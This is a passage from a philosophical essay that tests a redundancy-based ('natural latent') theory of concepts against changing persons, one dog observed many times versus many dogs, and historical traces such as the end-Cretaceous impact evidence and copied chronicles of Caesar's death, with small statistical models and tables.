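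Wentworth and Lorell face a similar circularity with dogs, because the general properties of dogs depend on which animals count as dogs, and which animals count as dogs depends on those properties. They answer that clustering algorithms routinely solve such problems. A clustering algorithm starts with a provisional grouping, estimates what the items in each group have in common, uses the estimate to revise the grouping, and repeats until nothing changes. The same procedure could plausibly find the edge of a rigid object. For the Moon, it would start with a few chunks of rock, estimate their common motion, add neighbouring chunks that share it, drop any that don't, and stop at the surface.

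A harder problem is that things which aren't single objects can also have both of the chair's latents. The seven stars of the Big Dipper, as seen from Earth, are an example. Their pattern has barely changed for centuries, so it is redundant across time-slices. They also move across the sky together, so at a known latitude, someone with a star chart could find one of the seven and work out where the other six were. Yet these stars are at different distances from us and don't form a solid body.

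Any other seven stars would pass as easily as the Big Dipper, and almost none of those groups has a name. This is a problem for a theory about concepts, even though people do have a concept of the Big Dipper. Pebbles raise the same problem, since each is as rigid as the Moon.

### Coordinates that hide the object

Choosing the parts also means choosing which quantities describe them. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate this with two particles whose positions are either both positive or both negative. Each position gives information about the other. But physicists can equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in that description nothing is redundant.

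Suppose that two particles of equal mass have normally distributed positions with the same spread and a correlation of 0.9. The positions share about 1.2 bits of information. The centre of mass and the separation share 0 bits, although they describe the two particles just as completely.

The chair's redundancy can disappear in the same way. Instead of listing where each piece is, one could give the position and orientation of the whole chair, then each piece's tiny displacement from its usual place. These quantities are roughly independent, so a description that already treats the chair as one object leaves no redundancy for the criterion to detect. The theory therefore has to start from a description that doesn't mention the chair.

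We could require each part to occupy its own region of space. A chair's leg meets this requirement, but its centre of mass doesn't, because it depends on all of the chair's pieces at once. Strasberg relies on something similar, taking the division of the environment into fragments as given and mentioning locality as one possible justification. The requirement seems reasonable, but it wouldn't tell us whether to use chunks, time-slices or photographs, because all of these can satisfy it.

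### A person who changes

The Moon's appearance also changes from night to night, but its orbit makes these changes predictable. People change in ways that are much harder to predict, which is a more serious problem for redundancy over time.

Suppose that a woman has a trait with two equally likely values, such as whether she enjoys parties, and that each year it flips with a probability of 0.05. The correlation between its values k years apart is (1 − 2 × 0.05)^k, or 0.9^k. If she has a thousand independent traits of this kind, her time-slices share the following:

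| Years apart | Correlation for each trait | Information shared by a thousand traits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 714 bits |
| 10 | 0.35 | 90 bits |
| 30 | 0.04 | 1.3 bits |

Neighbouring years share most of the 1,000 bits, but years three decades apart share almost nothing.

These traits therefore have no natural latent over her whole life. Strong redundancy requires that the latent be recoverable from any single year, including her first and her eightieth, so it could contain almost nothing about the traits. But mediation requires the latent to account for the large overlap between each year and the next. A list of each trait's values in every second year would do this, but it would have forty entries per trait and could not be recovered from a single year.

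Wentworth's Telephone theorem concerns chains like this one, in which each state depends only on the state before it. In his summary, information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run. Chan, Lang and Jenner caution that the theorem covers only the limit of an infinitely long chain. A human life is short enough that partly lost information still matters a great deal. For example, an old friend's knowledge of somebody may be ten years out of date and still be useful.

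Under the weak redundancy condition, the woman's entire history is approximately a natural latent. Mediation holds automatically, since someone who knows the whole history has nothing left to learn from any part of it. Redundancy holds approximately. If we leave out a year in the middle of her life, the years on either side nearly always show what each trait was, so only about 0.12 bits of uncertainty per trait remain. With monthly slices, this falls to about 0.009 bits, and the approximation keeps improving as the slices get thinner. But the same would be true of almost anything that changes slowly, and nobody's concept of a person is a complete biography.

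The redundancy criterion can treat a person's states at different times as parts, probably without taking sides in the metaphysical dispute over how things persist, because it needs only a variable for what the person was like at each time. On David Lewis's definition, which Meincke quotes in *The Disappearance of Change*, some things persist by having different temporal parts at different times, with no one part wholly present at more than one time. Other philosophers hold that the whole person is present at every moment. For them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Parts* explains, "you-yesterday" is only a stilted way of talking about what you were like yesterday.

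Meincke raises a related and more relevant objection, that change disappears on Lewis's view because none of the temporal parts itself changes. A strong natural latent over time-slices has a similar problem. It has one value for all the slices, so it leaves out whatever varied unpredictably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* describes change as something remaining numerically the same while its properties differ. The latent captures the properties that stayed the same, but it doesn't explain what makes the changed person the same person.

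### Relying on what lasts

One reply is that some of a person's features do last. The woman's genome stays almost the same throughout her life, so it is redundant across her time-slices as well as her cells. Her fingerprints and some scars last for decades. Her other traits have mostly been scrambled by the time she is fifty, so by the 2025 paper's reasoning about systems that partly stay the same, the lasting features would be a natural latent between her states at twenty and at fifty.

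This works only for slices that are far apart. From one year to the next, the woman also keeps her job, her haircut and most of her opinions, and the genome doesn't account for those. The latent over neighbouring years must therefore contain much more than the latent over distant ones. As with Tycho, the answer depends on the timescale, and the theory provides no way to choose between the answers.

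The larger difficulty is that most people don't know one another by their lasting features. Her friends have never seen her genome and may know nothing about her fingerprints. They think of her in terms of her face, voice, habits and the things she has done. A defender could plausibly say that the genome helps explain why her face stays recognisable, but that would explain at most part of her friends' concept of her. An identical twin would also have almost exactly the same genome, and her friends wouldn't think of the twins as one person.

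### Following a chain of overlaps

The other reply replaces the single latent for the whole life with a chain of latents. One latent captures most of what the woman's first and second years share, another does the same for her second and third years, and so on. Each latent overlaps heavily with the next, so someone who sees her regularly can keep revising what they know about her. The concept would then follow the chain. This seems closer to how people keep track of their friends, and it explains why somebody might fail to recognise a classmate after thirty years apart.

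A chain is not a natural latent, however, and lacks the same guarantees. Suppose Alice knew the woman at twenty and Bob knew her at fifty. If both had latents that met the right conditions over the same parts, the theorem would let Alice work out hers from Bob's. With a chain, errors can build up at every link. Knowing a trait's value in one year leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about its value the year before. Over thirty links, this adds up to a bound of about 8.6 bits, which is useless for a trait that carries only 1 bit. Alice's and Bob's descriptions of her changing traits are about as unrelated as descriptions of two different women would be.

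It's also unclear which slices should belong to the chain. Part of the task in Hawley's *How Things Persist* is to explain what binds a material thing together over time and distinguishes a natural object's career from an arbitrary one. Overlap partly answers this, because this year's slice of one woman shares far more with last year's slice of her than with last year's slice of her neighbour. But overlap doesn't determine where a chain should end. A person's body the day after death is physically very similar to their body the day before, so a chain based on physical similarity would continue past death.

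The two replies can even disagree about which later object is the original one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the puzzle of a ship whose owners replace its planks one by one, while someone builds a second ship from the old planks. Suppose the ship has 100 planks and the owners replace one a month. The repaired ship keeps 99 of its 100 planks from each month to the next, so a chain of overlaps connects it to the original. But after 100 months, all the original planks are in the second ship. Anyone who looked for lasting information in the planks, such as the grain of the wood, would therefore choose the second ship.

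Alice and Bob could settle their case by looking outside the two slices they know. The woman may have kept her name, and there may be dated photographs or people who knew her at thirty-five. These would let them trace the chain from one end to the other, even if almost nothing Alice remembers about her is still true.

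## Whether many observations of one instance can replace many instances

Someone who followed that woman for thirty years would have thousands of observations of a human being. They would know her well, but it's less clear how much they would know about people in general. If they would know a lot about people, redundancy across time-slices could supply concepts of kinds as well as of individuals, and a kind with only one known member would be much less of a problem for the redundancy criterion.

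Ruth Millikan's philosophy of concepts makes this substitution look reasonable, and so does the view, common among biologists, that a species is itself an individual. Both do this by treating the line between individuals and kinds as less important than it seems.

### Mama, milk and mouse

Millikan (1998), in *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds*, argues that a child's concepts of Mama, milk and mouse work in the same way. She calls all three "substances", meaning things about which one encounter can teach us something that applies at other encounters, for reasons other than coincidence. If we discover that Xavier knows Greek, that cats eat fish or that ice is slippery, it will probably still be true next time. The red square is not a substance, because nothing we learn from one red square applies to the next except what already applies to red things or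 to squares.

Resemblance has different causes in different substances. Xavier today resembles Xavier yesterday because the earlier Xavier produced the later one. Cats resemble one another partly because they inherit copies of the same genes, and chairs do so partly because people copy designs and have legs of similar lengths. A child can learn about a substance without knowing these causes. According to Millikan, she needs to be able to recognise it again, usually by many fallible signs such as a voice or footsteps, and to have some idea of which facts about it will carry over. She can tell at a glance that a new chair will stay climbable but that a new uncle may tire of being climbed on.

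Millikan later introduced the term "unicept" for what a single mind uses to collect information about one thing. In her 2017 book *Beyond Concepts*, a "unitracker" recognises which signals reaching the senses come from the same individual or kind. For example, somebody who sees a lion out of its cage and hears an angry roar can conclude that an angry lion is loose only if they recognise that the sight and sound have the same source. *What's Inside a Thinking Animal* (2014) describes the task as making one in the mind what was one in the environment, whether an object or a kind. This is close to the redundancy criterion, since both start from scattered signals that carry information about a common source.

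### Species as individuals

Ghiselin (1974), in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem*, argued that biologists had been wrong to treat species as classes. On his view a species is an individual with a proper name, like "Caesar". It has no instances, and its organisms are its parts. Hull (1978), in *A Matter of Individuality*, argued that species must be historical entities, located in space and time, to fill their role in evolutionary theory.

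Haber (2016), in *The individuality thesis (3 ways)*, explains the individuality thesis with an analogy from the biologist Willi Hennig. We can group the rivers of Europe by how salty or navigable they are, or by which drainage system they belong to. The thesis treats species in the second way, so a species' parts have to be related to one another but need not be similar. Brigandt, in *Biological species*, says this is still the dominant position, at least among biologists, although Xu and Lei (2025), in *Species individualism*, treat it as a matter of long-standing debate.

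Millikan draws on Ghiselin and Hull. She notes that a dog belongs to its species because its mother was a dog, not because it is like other dogs. She adds that some philosophers have instead treated an individual such as Xavier as a class of time-slices, each causing the next. Individuals and many kinds are deeply similar on either approach.

One can easily argue from what these writers say that one dog could stand in for many, though none of them concludes this. The concept of a dog consists of information that carries over between encounters with dogs. Every encounter with Fido is an encounter with a dog, so a hundred encounters with Fido are a hundred encounters with dogs. One might reply that Fido's time-slices are parts of an object, while Fido and Rex are instances of a kind. But if Ghiselin is right, Fido and Rex are also parts of an object, and the redundancy criterion is meant to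 apply whatever sort of thing the parts are. So whatever is redundant across encounters with Fido should give us the concept of a dog.

A hundred encounters with Fido aren't a fair sample of encounters with dogs, even though each one is an encounter with a dog. A simple statistical model shows how much this matters.

### One dog seen a hundred times

Let x(i,t) be a measurement of dog i on occasion t, such as how fast it runs. The model splits the measurement into three terms:

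x(i,t) = μ + a(i) + e(i,t).

Here μ is the average for the kind. The term a(i) is the lasting difference between dog i's average and μ, and has variance τ² across dogs. The term e(i,t) covers anything specific to the occasion, such as the dog's mood or a timing error, and has variance σ². Both a and e average zero. The model assumes that the observer picks dogs at random and that all these deviations are independent.

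Suppose the observer sees N dogs T times each and takes the average of all the measurements as an estimate of μ. This average equals μ, plus the average of N values of a, plus the average of NT values of e. Averaging n independent deviations divides their variance by n, so the variance of the error is

τ²/N + σ²/(NT).

T appears only in the second term, so looking at the same dogs more often reduces only the error that comes from odd occasions. Reducing the error that comes from odd dogs requires more dogs.

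With τ² = 1 and σ² = 4, the observer could spend a hundred looks in any of these ways:

| Dogs | Looks at each dog | Error variance for the kind's average | Error variance for one dog's own average, using only looks at that dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 4.00 |

A hundred observations of Fido give a very good estimate of how fast Fido runs but a poor estimate of how fast dogs run in general. Even if the observer watched Fido forever, the error variance of the estimate for dogs would never fall below 1. Observing six dogs once each would give a lower error variance, about 0.83.

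The observer does learn something about dogs from Fido, mostly from the early looks. Suppose her initial uncertainty about μ is normally distributed with a variance of 9. One look at Fido then gives her about 0.74 bits of information about μ, and a hundred looks give her 1.64 bits. The most she can learn about μ from Fido is 1.66 bits, so the first look provides nearly half of that. Seeing a hundred different dogs once each would give her 3.75 bits, and she would keep learning more about μ with each new dog.

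In the same model, the natural latent depends on how the parts are chosen. If the hundred looks at Fido are divided into two batches of fifty, each batch gives Fido's own average, μ + a(i), with an error variance of 0.08, and the batches are independent given that average. So μ + a(i) is approximately a natural latent over the batches, but μ is not. If μ were 1 higher and a(i) were 1 lower, every prediction about Fido would stay the same, so no number of looks at him could show how the sum divides between μ and a(i). For μ to be the natural latent, the parts have to be large sets of different dogs.

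Millikan comes close to this point when she remarks that more carries over between encounters with Xavier than between encounters with cats. Most of what is true of humans in general (μ in the model) carries over for him, along with his own stable properties (a(i)). Someone who had met only Xavier would know both sorts of fact but couldn't tell which were which, so his knowing Greek and his having a liver would look equally permanent.

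### The three-legged dog

Repeated observations of a three-legged dog can be misleading. Its number of legs hardly ever changes from one day to the next, so σ² is practically zero and a hundred looks at the dog will agree perfectly. "Three legs" is therefore a natural latent over the dog's time-slices, which is correct for this dog but wrong for dogs in general.

This is why Wentworth and Lorell take large sets of dogs as the parts, with perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 animals in each, not sorted by breed. If one dog in a hundred were missing a leg, a random set of 1,000 would contain about ten such dogs and almost certainly fewer than 25. Any two sets would then both show that dogs normally have four legs.

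The sets also need to be reasonably diverse. Wentworth and Lorell note that closely related dogs may resemble one another in ways that the general properties of dogs don't explain. If a hundred dogs came from one family and their values of a(i) had a correlation of 0.5, the error variance for the kind would be about 0.55 instead of 0.05, and adding more dogs from that family could not bring it below 0.5.

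Someone who has seen only one dog also can't tell how wrong they might be. They can estimate σ² from the spread among their measurements, but not τ², because they have no other dog to compare with Fido. An observer who forgot that all hundred looks were at one dog would make the mistake ecologists call pseudoreplication. They would find a variance of about 4, divide it by 100 and report an error variance of 0.04, when the correct figure is 26 times as large.

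This bears on an early objection to Millikan by Bloom (1998), who argued in *Different structures for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds* that concepts of Mama and of mice can't have the same structure, because even infants appreciate the difference between individuals and kinds. Millikan had written that the point of having the concept of a mouse is not to distinguish one mouse, Amos, from his brother. In *With Enemies Like These, I Don't Need Friends* (2014), she maintains that her claim of a common structure, rightly understood, doesn't conflict with the infant data.

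The model gives Bloom's distinction a practical use, since a learner who can't tell one mouse from another can't know whether a hundred looks are worth 1.04 or 0.05. However, Millikan had said explicitly that her remark was about applying such concepts, not acquiring them. Ignoring which mouse is which is risky for somebody who is still learning what mice are like, though it seems harmless for somebody who already knows.

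### Whether it helps to call a species an individual

These numbers stay the same if Ghiselin is right, because the formula requires only that i ranges over different dogs, whether they are members of a class or parts of a large, scattered individual. On his view, watching Fido for years amounts to examining one small part of that individual repeatedly. That wouldn't show what the other parts are like, just as a hundred photographs of the crater Tycho wouldn't show what the rest of the Moon looks like.

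The individuality thesis may even make things harder for the redundancy criterion, because if the parts of a species need only be related, they may not share much information. Haber cites the example of snakes, which have no limbs but belong to the tetrapods, or four-limbed animals, because they descend from them. He distinguishes the ancestry that defines a group from the features biologists use to identify its members. Looking for redundancy across living animals is a good way to find such features. It could also pick up ancestry to the extent that their genomes carry traces of it, but those traces would only be evidence of the relationship.

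The thesis is more helpful in suggesting that the same problem arises at every level. Someone who has seen only fir trees could examine thousands of them and learn very well what firs are like, but as a guide to trees they would have a sample of one species. The variance between species would stay in their error however many firs they saw, just as τ² does with one dog. In this respect a species is to a larger group what Fido is to his species. Millikan and Ghiselin are right that learning about an individual and learning about a kind have the same form, but that doesn't make observations at one level a substitute for observations at the next.

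### When one instance is enough

One exception is a kind whose members hardly differ. If τ² were 0.001 in the example, a hundred observations of one member would give the kind's average with an error variance of 0.041, almost as accurately as they would give that member's own value. Stuffs are often like this. Millikan says that one careful observation can settle a question such as a substance's melting point, which is plausible for pure ice. The same is true of some facts about animals. A zoologist who finds a heart in one cat can safely expect one in the next, but, as Millikan acknowledges, she can infer little about the second cat's coat colour from the first's.

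Whether τ² is small depends on the trait as well as the kind, and there is no general guarantee that it will be small in biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that biologists have struggled to find traits that all members of a species have and nothing else does. Even if every member had some genetic trait, mutation, recombination or random drift could remove it from some of their descendants.

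The observer also has to know that τ² is small, and she can't learn this from one instance. She has to rely on an explanation of why the members are alike, or on experience of similar kinds. For example, a good reason to trust a single sample of ice is knowing that ice is a pure substance with a fixed structure, rather than having a hundred matching measurements of that sample.

The other exception is an individual that passes, over time, through all the states that members of its kind can be in. For example, rolling one fair die 600 times gives each number about a hundred times, and so does rolling 600 fair dice once each. Mathematicians call a process ergodic when the average over one long run matches the average over all the members at one time. For such a process, many observations of one member can replace a large sample.

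By contrast, each coin in a bag of badly made coins keeps its own bias, so a million flips of one coin reveal its bias very precisely but not the average bias in the bag. Wentworth's frictionless billiard table is a mixed case. The balls might well pass through nearly every arrangement open to them. If so, someone who watched one table for long enough would learn how the balls tend to be arranged on any similar table with the same energy. But they would learn nothing about how much energy other tables have, because the total energy of the table they watched never changes.

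In the model, ergodicity means that a(i) varies over time across the whole range of values found in the kind. Suppose that it drifts as the woman's traits did, with a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, and that the observer looks once per step. After 100 looks at a single member, the error variance for the kind is about 0.21, compared with 1.04 when a(i) is fixed. After 1,000 looks it is about 0.02, and it keeps falling towards zero.

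A human life is too short for this to help much. Recording such a trait in the woman every year for 80 years, without measurement error, would teach us about as much about people in general as measuring five people once each. This also assumes that her traits drift around the same average as everyone else's. Many traits don't drift at all. Fido's owner can learn something about both puppies and old dogs by watching him age, but Fido's breed will never change.

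Ergodicity also weakens the concept of the individual. If a member's trait varies over the kind's whole range, then in the long run it no longer distinguishes that member from another, and only μ remains redundant across widely separated time-slices. If it doesn't, the latent over those time-slices is μ + a(i), which describes the individual and can't be separated into its two terms. So for any one trait, a long series of observations can provide a lasting description of the individual or a good estimate for the kind, but it can provide both only if the members barely differ, and then there is little distinctive about the individual to describe.

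### What remains of Millikan's view

Statistically, observing one dog many times is a poor substitute for observing many dogs, but this is compatible with most of what Millikan says. She never claims that a single individual reveals everything about its kind, and she treats knowing what carries over as part of having the concept. Roughly, this means knowing which traits have a small τ² and which have a small σ². A child who has met only one dog must get that knowledge elsewhere, perhaps from experience of other animals. How well people generalise from one example in this way matters most for rare kinds.

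We can also learn things about a kind from repeated encounters with the same members that we can't learn from single encounters. Someone who saw a hundred dogs once each would observe a total variance of about 5, but couldn't tell whether the dogs differed from one another or each dog varied from day to day. To separate τ² from σ², they would have to see at least some of the dogs twice. Similarly, a person could see a thousand caterpillars and a thousand butterflies without learning that one turns into the other, but could find this out by keeping a single caterpillar in a jar. The best way to learn about a kind is therefore often to follow several members over time.

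Millikan could also reply that the error variance measures how much somebody knows about dogs, not whether they have a concept of dogs. On her view, a concept something like points to a natural unit, and it can keep pointing there even if the person's beliefs are badly wrong. A two-year-old who calls a lion "kitty" may simply be mistaken about cats. In *Unicepts* (2025), she concludes that people can think of the same thing in quite different ways. By this standard, a child whose only dog has three legs could have a concept of dogs and still believe something false about them.

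A defender of the redundancy criterion could say something similar, since a person can have a latent in their model without knowing its value. The child's model might contain a variable for the normal number of legs, and she might have a bad estimate of it. But looking repeatedly at one dog gives her no reason to include separate variables for this dog and for dogs in general, because their sum alone predicts everything she has seen. She has to get the division from elsewhere, perhaps from other kinds of animal or from hearing adults use one word for her dog and for others.

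Millikan needs an answer to the same question. In *Reply to Nick Shea*, she says that what a unicept is of depends on the source of the information it links together. If all the child's information came from Fido, all of it came from a dog, so the source alone doesn't determine whether she is thinking of him or of his kind. Millikan's 1998 account gives a better answer by treating the concept as an ability. A child who expects the next dog to bark is already using what she learned from Fido to deal with dogs. If she expects only Fido to bark, she has so far learned only about him.

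Taxonomists separate these two roles. When they name a species, they choose one specimen, called the type, to carry the name. Mayr (1982), in *Comments on David Hull's Paper on Exemplars and Type Specimens*, stresses that the type is not meant to be particularly typical. It serves as a reference when there is doubt about which species a name belongs to, and it needs to show only some of the features that set the species apart. One animal is enough to fix what the name refers to, even if it is the smallest or palest of its kind, but biologists need other specimens to find out whether it is unusual.

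## One-off events and the traces they leave

Nobody can measure a past event again, as a taxonomist can with a type specimen. Any redundancy in the information about the event must therefore be in its own parts or in the records it left, which geologists and historians usually call traces.

The parts of an event share information. Someone who saw one senator stab Caesar would have known where and when the others were attacking, and whom. But nearly everyone who has a concept of the assassination was born long after it and can learn about any of the blows only through texts and other records, so for them all of the redundancy has to come from those records.

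### Overdetermined by its effects

A thesis David Lewis proposed in 1979 seems to guarantee plenty of redundant records. He defined a determinant of a fact as a minimal set of conditions that, together with the laws of nature, guarantees the fact. A fact is overdetermined if it has several determinants at one time. As Derek Turner (2005) summarises the thesis in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science*, later affairs usually overdetermine earlier ones, but the reverse is rare.

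The philosopher Carol Cleland has used this asymmetry to defend geology, palaeontology and similar sciences against the charge that they are inferior because they can't test their hypotheses by experiment. In *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, Cleland (2002) argued that historical scientists reason differently but on equally good grounds. In *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, Cleland (2011) gives the example of an explosive volcanic eruption, which leaves ash, debris, magma and a large crater. A geologist can infer the eruption from a tiny fraction of this material, and an enormous number of different small samples would each be enough.

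Cleland attributes the asymmetry to two physical regularities. Processes such as eruptions are irreversible, and waves spread outwards from their source. A local event therefore has effects over a wide area, whereas a future event usually depends on many separate conditions, and any one place contains only a few of them.

Overdetermination is very similar to the redundancy condition. Lewis's version would be an exact form of strong redundancy, with each determinant treated as a part that removes all uncertainty about the event. This is probably too strong for real traces, since a patch of ash could have had some other origin. Cleland claims only that such inferences are usually reliable, which fits the approximate conditions better. Her small collections of debris also resemble the batches of die rolls, because a collection can reveal what a single grain doesn't. But neither version includes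 anything like the mediation condition, so a thousand traces could overdetermine an event even if 999 of them were copies of the first.

### The end-Cretaceous impact

About 66 million years ago, at the end of the Cretaceous period, most species died out, including all the dinosaurs except birds. In many places a thin layer of clay marks this moment in the rock. The physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, wanted to know how long the clay had taken to form, so they measured its iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but reaches the surface steadily in meteorite dust.

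Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues (1980), in *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction*, reported that iridium near Gubbio in Italy rose to about 30 times the background level, far more than they had expected. None of the other 27 elements they first measured there even doubled relative to the general pattern. To check that the increase wasn't just local, they analysed clay from Denmark, where the increase was about 160 times, and they also reported an increase of about 20 times in New Zealand. They proposed that an asteroid had struck the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block sunlight for several years.

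Iridium alone didn't settle whether there had been an impact. As Cleland recounts, volcanoes also bring iridium-rich material up from the mantle, and huge eruptions were under way in India at around that time. In 1984, researchers reported that the boundary clay also contained quartz grains with cross-hatched fractures, which geologists then knew only from meteorite craters and the sites of nuclear explosions. According to Cleland, the iridium and this shocked quartz together convinced most scientists that there had been an impact, before anyone had linked it to a crater.

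The 1980 paper estimated that an asteroid 10 km across would leave a crater about 200 km wide. Geologists later identified a crater of about this size, Chicxulub, buried under Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula. Schulte, Alegret and colleagues (2010), in *The Chicxulub Asteroid Impact and Mass Extinction at the Cretaceous-Paleogene Boundary*, reviewed evidence from more than 350 sites around the world. The debris from the impact is 80 metres thick or more in parts of Central America, but only 2 to 5 millimetres thick at marine sites over 5,000 km from the crater.

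Different traces reveal different facts about the impact:

| Fact | Traces that reveal it |
|---|---|
| An unusual amount of iridium arrived at the end of the Cretaceous | The clay from Italy, Denmark or New Zealand |
| The asteroid was of a carbon-rich type | The clay from any of three sites where chemists measured ruthenium |
| The asteroid was roughly 10 km across | The clay from one site, though different sites give different sizes |
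| It landed in or near the Gulf of Mexico | The debris from several sites compared, or the crater alone |
| It set off tsunamis in the Gulf | Deposits around the Gulf |
| The crater's exact position and shape | The crater alone |

The first two facts come closest to strong redundancy. *Ruthenium isotopes show the Chicxulub impactor was a carbonaceous-type asteroid*, by Fischer-Gödde, Tusch and colleagues, reports the ruthenium measurements, which gave the same result at all three sites.

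The asteroid's size is less redundant. Alvarez and colleagues estimated its mass as

M = sA / f,

where s is the mass of iridium per square centimetre of the clay, A is the Earth's surface area, and f is the fraction of a typical meteorite that is iridium. They then allowed for the material that never reached the stratosphere. The clay from Gubbio implied a diameter of 6.6 km. The Danish clay contained about ten times as much iridium, which implied 14 km. Each site shows that the asteroid was several kilometres wide, but a more precise figure would include features of the local seabed.

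The asteroid's landing place meets only the weak redundancy condition. The thickness of the debris at one site gives, at best, a rough distance from the impact, so finding the place requires comparing several sites. Leaving out any one of 350 sites would make almost no difference. The crater's shape doesn't meet even the weak condition, because leaving out the crater would lose most of the information about its shape.

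Neither iridium nor quartz shows the fact that most people associate with the impact, which is that it killed the dinosaurs. Cleland describes how palaeontologists remained unconvinced until they had examined fossils from just before and just after the impact. In some places, for example, pollen from flowering plants is abundant right up to the clay, and fern spores replace it immediately above, much as ferns colonise land after a modern eruption. The popular concept of the event therefore combines information from at least two sets of traces, and neither set contains all of it.

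Combining traces also requires deciding which ones belong to the same event. Some researchers have argued that the Chicxulub impact happened about 300,000 years before the extinction, and that either a second impact or the Indian eruptions caused the extinction. Schulte and colleagues reply that fragments in the boundary layer match the rocks at Chicxulub in composition and age, and that continuous deep-sea sediments show neither the proposed gap nor a second large impact. Settling the question therefore took more evidence than the presence of an iridium layer at every site.

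### Traces that fade

An event that scattered debris over the whole planet is a very favourable example. Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, ask more generally how much we can learn about the past from the present. They consider systems that change in random steps, as the woman's traits did, and that have a finite number of states and fixed probabilities of change. If such a system can eventually get from any state to any other, and can stay in the same state for a step, the mutual information between past and present falls towards zero exponentially as the time between them grows.

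A second result, the data processing inequality, holds even when the probabilities change. If an early event affects the present only through a later event, the present can't carry more information about the early event than the later event did, or more than it carries about the later event. Later steps can't restore information about the early event once it has been lost.

How much a trace reveals also depends on whether it would have come about anyway. Suppose all 100 animals in a population now have a certain trait, and a biologist wants to know whether 50 or only 5 of them had it in the distant past. For a population without mutation, Sober and Steel's formula for how many times more probable the present observation is if i animals had the trait than if j did is

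(1 − c^i) / (1 − c^j),

where c is below 1 if natural selection favours the trait and above 1 if selection opposes it. With c = 0.9, the observation is only about 2.4 times as probable if 50 animals had the trait, because it could easily have spread from 5. If the trait spread purely by chance, a simpler formula, i/j, gives a factor of 10. With c = 1.1, the factor is about 190, since a harmful trait would hardly ever have taken over from such a small start. Similarly, the iridium was good evidence because so few other events could have left it all over the world.

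Sober and Steel also describe how branching can make up for lost information. Suppose scribes are copying a text in which some detail has two equally likely values, and each scribe gets it wrong 10% of the time. After a single line of twenty copies, the last manuscript carries less than 0.0001 bits about the original detail. But if scribes make two copies of every manuscript, the latest generation as a whole will always retain some of the information. In this two-valued case, with b copies of each manuscript and an error rate of ε, some information survives indefinitely if

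b(1 − 2ε)² > 1.

If a yes-or-no record and each of its copies are copied twice, with an error rate below about 14.6% per copy, the latest copies together still carry information about the original, however many generations have passed. An early event whose record was copied along many lines can therefore be better recorded than a later one whose record was copied along few.

Many events leave no lines of descent. No surviving source records how long Caesar's last breath lasted. Its molecules are still around. A breath contains roughly 10²² molecules, and the atmosphere contains roughly 10²² breaths of air, so anyone who inhales today will probably take in about one of Caesar's. But the molecules have mixed so thoroughly with the rest of the air that no one can learn anything about the breath from them.

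This is a problem for the redundancy criterion because people can still have a definite thought about that breath. They can wonder whether it lasted more than two seconds, and the question presumably has a correct answer, even though practically no information specific to that breath is redundant across anything that exists now.

Cleland replies that we shouldn't be too quick to assume traces are lost. Turner had cited the colours of dinosaurs as something palaeontologists would never discover. In 2008, researchers found preserved pigment granules in a fossil feather, and by 2010 two teams had inferred the colour patterns of small feathered dinosaurs. Cleland's examples show that some traces are degraded rather than destroyed, but she accepts that an event could leave no trace at all. The examples also don't help much with the objection about thought, because people could wonder what colour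 a dinosaur was long before 2008, and finding the pigment didn't make their question more definite.

A defender could instead point out that "Caesar's last breath" is a description built from other concepts, and that there are many records of Caesar and many instances of breathing. This seems right, but it narrows what redundancy explains. Redundancy may explain the component concepts, but the ability to combine them explains why the thought is about one particular breath.

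### A thousand copies of one source

Copying can preserve a text for centuries, whether or not the copies carry information about the event it describes. Suppose one source, S, states whether Caesar spoke as he died, and a thousand chroniclers copy its answer. Call what actually happened E. The two conditions pick out S as the latent, although the large, consistent set of chronicles makes E look like the obvious choice.

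S meets the mediation condition because the chroniclers' only information came from S, so once we know S's account, one chronicle can't help predict another. E does not meet it, because if S was wrong, all the chronicles share the mistake, and even someone who knew what Caesar did could learn from one chronicle what mistake to expect in the rest.

S also satisfies the redundancy condition if the chroniclers copied accurately, because any one chronicle is then enough to work out what S said. But a chronicle determines E only if S was certain to be right. By the data processing inequality, all thousand chronicles together can't carry more information about E than S did. S is therefore a natural latent over the chronicles and, by the uniqueness theorem, in effect the only one.

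To put numbers on this, suppose that both answers were equally likely beforehand, S had a 10% chance of being wrong either way, and the copying was perfect. The first row below describes any two of the chronicles. The second replaces one of them with the account of an independent witness, W, who also had a 10% chance of being wrong:

| Pair of accounts | Information they share | Information they still share given E | Uncertainty about E given both |
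|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of S | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| One copy of S and one of W | 0.32 bits | 0 bits | 0.26 bits |

The two copies agree perfectly, but nearly half of the information they share is about S alone, not the event. S and W share less information, but all of it comes from the event. Adding 998 more copies of S to the first row would leave the uncertainty about E at 0.47 bits, while adding one independent witness reduces it to 0.26 bits.

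Adding one more witness doesn't make E a natural latent. E mediates between S and W, but neither account is reliable enough to satisfy strong redundancy. With two groups of nine independent witnesses, each witness having the same 10% error rate, the majority in either group would be wrong less than once in a thousand times, so E would be very close to a natural latent over the two groups.

Even this works only if the parts are independent testimony. If the parts were a thousand chronicles, half copied from S and half from W, the copies of S would still share mistakes that E doesn't explain. A latent would have to include both S and W to meet the mediation condition, and nobody could recover W from a copy of S. Historians therefore have to work out who copied whom before they can treat agreement as evidence. For example, Plutarch, Suetonius and Appian all give Caesar 23 wounds, while Nicolaus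 of Damascus gives 35. If the first three relied on one earlier account, they count as one witness to the number.

Cleland's account of historical explanation gives a similar result. According to her, scientists get the most from explanations that appeal to a last common cause, the most recent cause that all the traces in a set share. For the chronicles, that is S. Her example is the last universal common ancestor of all known life on Earth. Living things use the same genetic code and nearly the same set of amino acids, but these similarities lead back only to that ancestor, which was already a complex organism, and not directly to the origin of life, from which all living things also descend.

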